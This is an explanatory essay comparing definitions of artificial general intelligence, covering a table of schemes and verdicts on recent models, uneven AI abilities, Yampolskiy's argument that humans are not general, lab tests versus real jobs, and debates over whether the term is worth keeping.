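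Forrester admits that its evidence is uneven. The evidence is strongest for tool-building. In another of ARC Prize's tests, which let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote small programs for each game, such as a maze solver and a tracker for moving guards, without being told to. Learning only just passes, because Astra lost whatever it had learned in a game when the run ended. The evidence for collaboration is weaker still. Astra can ask a user to clarify a goal, but it doesn't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would.

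The main problem is that a system can reach Forrester's first stage of AGI, "competent", without being autonomous or general. It needs to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision, whereas Forrester's general definition of AGI requires it to act autonomously across domains. DeepMind's scheme defines "competent" differently, requiring skill at most cognitive tasks. Forrester and Marcus could agree about everything Astra did in the games and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

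## Why human-level performance and AGI come apart

Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra varied with the definition of AGI used. The table below compares the main definitions. In the last column, "not assessed" means that nobody appears to have published a verdict on a model from 2025 or 2026.

| Scheme | Compared with | Tasks | Threshold | Stage it calls AGI | Verdict on recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
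| Nilsson's employment test | People in ordinary jobs | Paid jobs, including manual ones | Acceptable work | Passing ("human-level AI") | Not assessed |
| DeepMind's levels | Adults with the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks | 50th percentile | Competent | Genewein and colleagues: "not yet general enough" |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | Every cognitive task | No failures | Minimal AGI | Legg, 2025: not reached |
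| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Full marks in all ten | 100% | GPT-5: 57% |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Better and cheaper | None | Not assessed |
| Metaculus's "first general AI system" | Fixed pass marks | Four tests, one with a robot | Pass all four | Passing | Still open in July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than them | Meeting the threshold | Not assessed |
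| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Most experts, given time *t* | Most cognitive tasks | Better than them | Every stage, with its time attached | Not assessed |
| Cotra's parity | The people in an industry | That industry's work | Losing the AIs does more damage than losing the people | None | Cotra, 2026: not reached in AI research |
| AI Futures Project | The best experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good | Top-expert-dominating AI | Not reached by August 2026 |
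| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Better, with high autonomy | Meeting the definition | Ball: Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualifies. Todd: GPT-5.4 doesn't |
| OpenAI's five levels | Mostly nobody | From conversation to running an organisation | Doing the activity | None | Not assessed |
| Aguirre's grades | Average people, then experts, then top experts | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Top-expert level, unsupervised | Full AGI, above "weak" and "partial" AGI | o3: perhaps partial AGI in some fields |
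| Four phases | Ordinary people, then all of humanity | A wide range | Differs by phase | All four | Chatbots: Below-human AGI |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter | None | Not assessed |
| Chen and his colleagues | Individual people | Several domains | Strong, without mastering everything | Having general intelligence | Already reached |
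| ARC Prize | People learning something new | Any skill a human can learn | Learns as efficiently | Meeting the definition | GPT-6 Astra: no claim that it is AGI |
| Forrester | Nobody in particular | Work in one domain, supervised | Effective work | Competent, the first of four stages | GPT-6 Astra: just reached |

Every judgement cited here that a model is AGI relies on a definition that allows a system to lack some abilities nearly all people have. No recent model has been judged to be AGI under a definition that requires human performance at every task, or virtually every task.

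### The weakest skill arrives last

According to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, the differences between definitions of AGI have started to matter because AI's abilities are jagged. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met most definitions at about the same time. Instead, it could meet them many years apart.

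Suppose a developer steadily improves an AI system, and it reaches two standards at each of six tasks in the following years. The figures are invented.

| Task | Matches a typical adult | Beats every human |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Translating | Year 2 | Year 6 |
| Programming | Year 3 | Year 8 |
| Drafting contracts | Year 4 | Year 9 |
| Reading diagrams | Year 8 | Year 12 |
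| Learning a job over several months | Year 10 | Year 15 |

The system reaches human level at most of the six tasks in year 4 and at all of them in year 10, when it is already superhuman at four. It is never "human-level" in the sense of being about as good as a person at everything, because until year 10 it is worse than a typical adult at some task, and from year 3 it is better than everyone at another.

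This result depends on a strong skill's head start, which is how long it has been at human level when the weakest skill gets there, and its climb, which is how long it takes to go from the level of the typical adult to that of the best human. Contract drafting has a head start of six years and a climb of five, so it is superhuman by the time the weakest skill reaches human level, while reading diagrams is not, because it has a head start of two years and a climb of four. If every climb took ten years, the system of year 10 would not be superhuman at any skill.

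Going from typical adult performance to superhuman performance can take a long time at tasks like translation, where the best people are far better than a typical adult. Other tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have a maximum level of performance that people can already reach, so no machine can be superhuman at them. Genewein and colleagues therefore seem right to claim only that the first AGI will be superhuman at *many* tasks, which they infer from the strengths of current models. This is safer than claiming that it will be superhuman at most tasks, which would require evidence about how long it takes to get from typical to superhuman performance.

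The last skill an AI system gains may also matter more than the others. A system that drafts contracts better than any lawyer is of limited use to a law firm if it can't remember what the client decided last month. Once it can, the firm can suddenly use all the system's other strengths. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025 that people would probably feel AI's transformative effects long before it was humanlike in every respect. Anyone who waits for AI to reach human level at its weakest task before preparing for those effects will start too late.

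### Human-level without being general, and the reverse

A system could match people at every task on a list and still be unable to learn a task that isn't on it. Such a system would be human-level but not general. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to satisfying the most popular definition of AGI, the ability to do any intellectual task a human can, without having whatever the definition was meant to capture. By contrast, Toner describes ChatGPT at its 2022 release as clearly general in a way that earlier AI was not, but below human level in most ways.

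Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, makes the more radical claim that people aren't general intelligences either. He imagines a company inviting you to try its new human-level AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things, so its AI can't either. His argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
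2. Machines can learn some things that no human can learn without a computer.
3. So humans are not general, and an AI limited to human abilities is not AGI.
4. A real AGI could learn everything that can be learned efficiently, which makes it the same thing as superintelligence.

For the second step, Yampolskiy lists tasks that narrow AI could already do in 2020, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing or telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. LeCun is sure that if a surgeon cut them and reconnected them at random, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well, although no information would be missing.

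The conclusion follows, but mostly because the first step sets a very high standard. One skill that a person can't learn is enough to disqualify all of humanity, and most machines would fail the same test. Many image-recognition networks are built to treat neighbouring points in a picture as related, so they too would do worse if someone scrambled the points.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to LeCun's version of the argument. They say that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper LeCun co-wrote. They reply that people never have enough time, memory or data, so in practice they can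 handle only a tiny share of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see what they are missing. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with a computer.

That is true of people, but every computer also has limited time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and conclude that no AI can be fully general either. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Yampolskiy thinks an AI that could choose among many algorithms would escape the theorem, but its rule for choosing would itself be an algorithm, so the theorem would still apply. His definition is a better defence because it covers only what can be learned efficiently, and most problems in the theorem's average have no pattern to learn.

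Yampolskiy also claims that his definitions settle the debate over whether AI would pass quickly from AGI to superintelligence, because they make the two the same. But AI would still have to get from human level to AGI, and a definition can't determine whether that would take days or decades.

His distinction is useful even for someone who rejects the rest of his argument. "Human-level" compares a machine with people, while "general" describes the range of things it can do or learn, so you can know that a machine is one without knowing whether it is the other.

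### A standard that no person meets

Aguirre's full AGI must match top experts at roughly everything, which no human does. Much lower standards also exclude most people. Burnell and colleagues say that an AI above the human median in all ten of their cognitive faculties matches at least half of their human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one person in a thousand. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, though, and if scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be one in eleven.

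So the objection that a definition excludes nearly everyone applies to more than the extreme cases. How much it matters depends on the purpose of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "human-level AI", which has the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, from "economy-level AI", which would have the specialised know-how of all of them combined. A hospital employs surgeons, accountants and cooks. To replace its staff, AI would have to be good enough at each of those jobs, even though no single employee could do them all.

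Expert performance in every field is a sensible standard for deciding when AI could replace a whole workforce, but a poor one for human-level intelligence. No person is an expert in every field, so an AI's failure to be one doesn't show that it is nowhere near human intelligence.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects human-level intelligence as a standard for AGI, calling it a sociological comparison and not a definition. Its reasons include the differences between people and the lack of an agreed set of tasks. These are good reasons to specify which people and tasks to compare, but not to give up the comparison, since employers make similar comparisons when hiring. One option would be to compare AI with typical adults who have had a month's training at each task, which is enough time to learn a booking system but not surgery.

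### Passing tests and doing the work

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a "category error" to use laboratory tests to judge whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs. They think job performance depends partly on what people allow the AI to do and how they organise work around it. Their example is a medical researcher. Society won't let an AI run large experiments on people by itself, so it can't do the whole job however capable it is.

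The example combines ability with permission, which Morris and colleagues deliberately separated. An AI that could run a drug trial well but isn't allowed to is very different from one that would run it badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about evidence is stronger. They doubt that anyone can build a convincing imitation of a messy workplace, so they think we won't know whether AI can do most jobs until people use it widely. This seems too pessimistic about small trials. A hospital can have an AI draft real discharge letters for a month and count the mistakes before AI is widely used elsewhere. But a good result would be evidence only about discharge letters at that hospital, and covering "most economically valuable work" would take a great many such trials.

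They also describe a possible successor to o3 that could find any web page and run any program it downloaded. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, and it might meet several definitions of AGI. But they expect it to fail badly at many real tasks, partly because it couldn't learn from experience. Most people find booking travel easy, yet in 2025 nobody had released a useful AI agent for it.

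Even supporters of cognitive tests accept that the tests miss a good deal. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their ten faculties leave out speed, although an assistant that books a flight in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. The faculties also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. Two systems with identical scores could therefore be very different to work with.

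Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never use the model without them. They admit the awkward result that the same model would become more intelligent when someone improved its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. That is acceptable for someone deciding whether to use a system, because the tools come with it, but it is more of a problem for a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned.

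OpenAI's research agents needed help, which supports the distinction between tests and jobs, as do Naam's findings about the company's real research. A test score is still useful evidence, since a system that fails an easy test of reading diagrams will probably struggle with an engineer's drawings. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a system can do the job, because the job also requires many things the test leaves out.

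### Is the term worth keeping?

Toner thinks people should stop using "AGI". Like Ord, she compares the term to a cloud, useful from far away but not from close up. In the early 2000s, when AI meant programs that filtered spam or read postcodes, "AGI" pointed in a clear direction. The best systems are now inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Someone who says "AGI" may mean o3 with tools or an AI that could run civilisation.

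Toner suggests that anyone who expects AGI to change everything should name the specific development that would do it, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs people, or AI that deserves moral consideration. This is good advice because each of these would have different effects and could come at a different time. These terms still need definitions, though, since "as adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans.

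She would keep "superintelligence" as a rough word for AI far more capable than today's. A reader replied that people were already defining that term in misleading ways too. The American government has since applied the term to all AI, so the reader's worry looks justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. They don't expect AI to gain any ability whose arrival everyone would notice, and they think businesses will need decades to adapt to AI, as they did with electricity and computers. A company's announcement of AGI would therefore give nobody a reason to act. OpenAI's former contract with Microsoft was an exception, but only because the two companies had agreed that an announcement would have consequences.

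They apply a similar argument to the danger of losing control of AI. They distinguish an AI's *capability*, which is what it can do, such as proving a theorem, from its *power*, which is what people let it do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. They conclude that people can keep AI as a tool however capable it becomes, and expect business incentives and regulation to help.

The weakness of this argument is that it depends on many developers and users continuing to make the same choice. Slow adoption across the economy would also not prevent harm from a single misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, and want early-warning systems for it. They point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improving AI, so a warning system should look for self-improvement directly.

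*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a very different view of the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want policy to depend on three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI could fail to count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car, and still threaten national security. For weapons, they propose a trial in which amateurs in a closed environment try to build something dangerous with AI's help. Such a trial measures what people can do with the AI, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is human-level.

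For governments this is probably the best of the alternatives, because officials would know what to do with a result. If amateurs succeed at the virology task, for example, the developer should restrict access. But someone must still decide what counts as "expert-level", and a short list can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. A broad measure of ability could at least show that a system can do many new things, some perhaps harmful.

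In March 2025, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that there was "no clear finish line" for AGI. In October, they co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which has a scale with a finish line at 100%. The two papers are compatible if the scale is for measuring progress and the list of capabilities is for making policy.

The argument for keeping AGI as a rough shared target is that a field can aim at something it hasn't defined exactly. Burnell and colleagues call AGI a critical milestone and think that a machine with all of humanity's cognitive abilities would have countless uses. Goldfeder and colleagues consider the objection that a loose definition can still guide research, but argue that the wording of a whole field's goal matters, because believing that humans are general encourages researchers to imitate humans and ignore useful things that humans can't do. They propose instead an AI that can learn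 to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do what people can't. They would measure how quickly it learns a new task. Researchers can test this, but the word "important" is about as vague as "most".

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to any single target and recommend many specific goals instead. They think the word "AGI" encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. They concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids these problems, and cite DeepMind's levels as an attempt at one.

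A rough target, like Ord's broad milestones, is good enough for planning a career. Contracts, laws and bets need a more precise one, because someone must eventually decide whether AI has reached it.

### Moving the goalposts in both directions

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI is a "constantly moving goalpost", because people change the criteria whenever specialised AI masters a task they once thought required human intellect. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, worries that people will lower the standard instead. In his letter *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, he suggests that the easiest way might be to redefine the term. He understood AGI to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He then thought this was at least decades away, which made an easier definition tempting.

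Ng's example is a robot that recognised itself in a mirror. Many news reports called it self-aware, which was true if self-awareness is defined as recognising oneself in a mirror. But most readers didn't know about that definition, so they thought the robot had what *they* meant by self-awareness. The same thing can happen with AGI. Someone who reads that GPT-6 Astra has reached Forrester's first stage of AGI may not realise that a system can reach that stage while working in a single field under close supervision.

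It can be reasonable to change the standard for AGI. Deep Blue showed that chess was weaker evidence of general ability than Good had thought, so it was reasonable to raise the standard afterwards. Lowering it can also be reasonable, since someone who wants to know when AI will transform office work doesn't need to test whether it can repair a roof.

A change to the standard for AGI is more suspicious when it comes after a result and suits the person making it. ARC Prize avoids that suspicion in the case of Astra because it set its standard in advance. Commercial incentives can favor or discourage declaring AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies have promised AGI within a few years and that some of the companies' value may rest on those promises, which gives them a strong reason to declare that they have achieved it. Microsoft had reason to oppose a declaration while one could have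 ended its access to OpenAI's technology. A critic who has predicted for years that AGI is far away also has a reputational reason to deny that it has arrived.

### The values inside a definition

Even a fixed definition of AGI reflects someone's view of what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, like health, because calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval. A definition of AGI therefore includes choices that no experiment can settle. OpenAI's charter counts only work with economic value. DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, although these are no harder to measure. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that language models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, which implies that arithmetic and factual accuracy, two of the models' weaknesses at the time, are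 less important.

Most definitions of AGI are based on what one AI can do alone, so helping a group of people work better together doesn't count. Many also treat intelligence as skill at achieving a goal, whatever the goal is. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart suggest that intelligence could include judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. By that standard, an AI that carried out a foolish order perfectly would be less intelligent than one that questioned it.

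They also doubt that DeepMind's levels can be the neutral common language that Morris and colleagues wanted for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The best scale for one purpose may not be the best for another. A regulator worried about fraud, for instance, would want to know how well a model deceives people, but a scale built to track progress might barely measure that.

The three critics want people to state the values behind the definitions openly and to give more of those affected a say in choosing them. They say they don't regard values as a flaw, and their criticism doesn't make the definitions wrong. It also applies to the proposed alternatives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang chose three capabilities that threaten national security, and someone more concerned about unfair hiring or lost jobs would have chosen others. Nurses, translators and parents could reasonably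 help decide which tasks matter. Testers would then have to find out whether a model can do those tasks, and they should give its results more weight than anyone's values.
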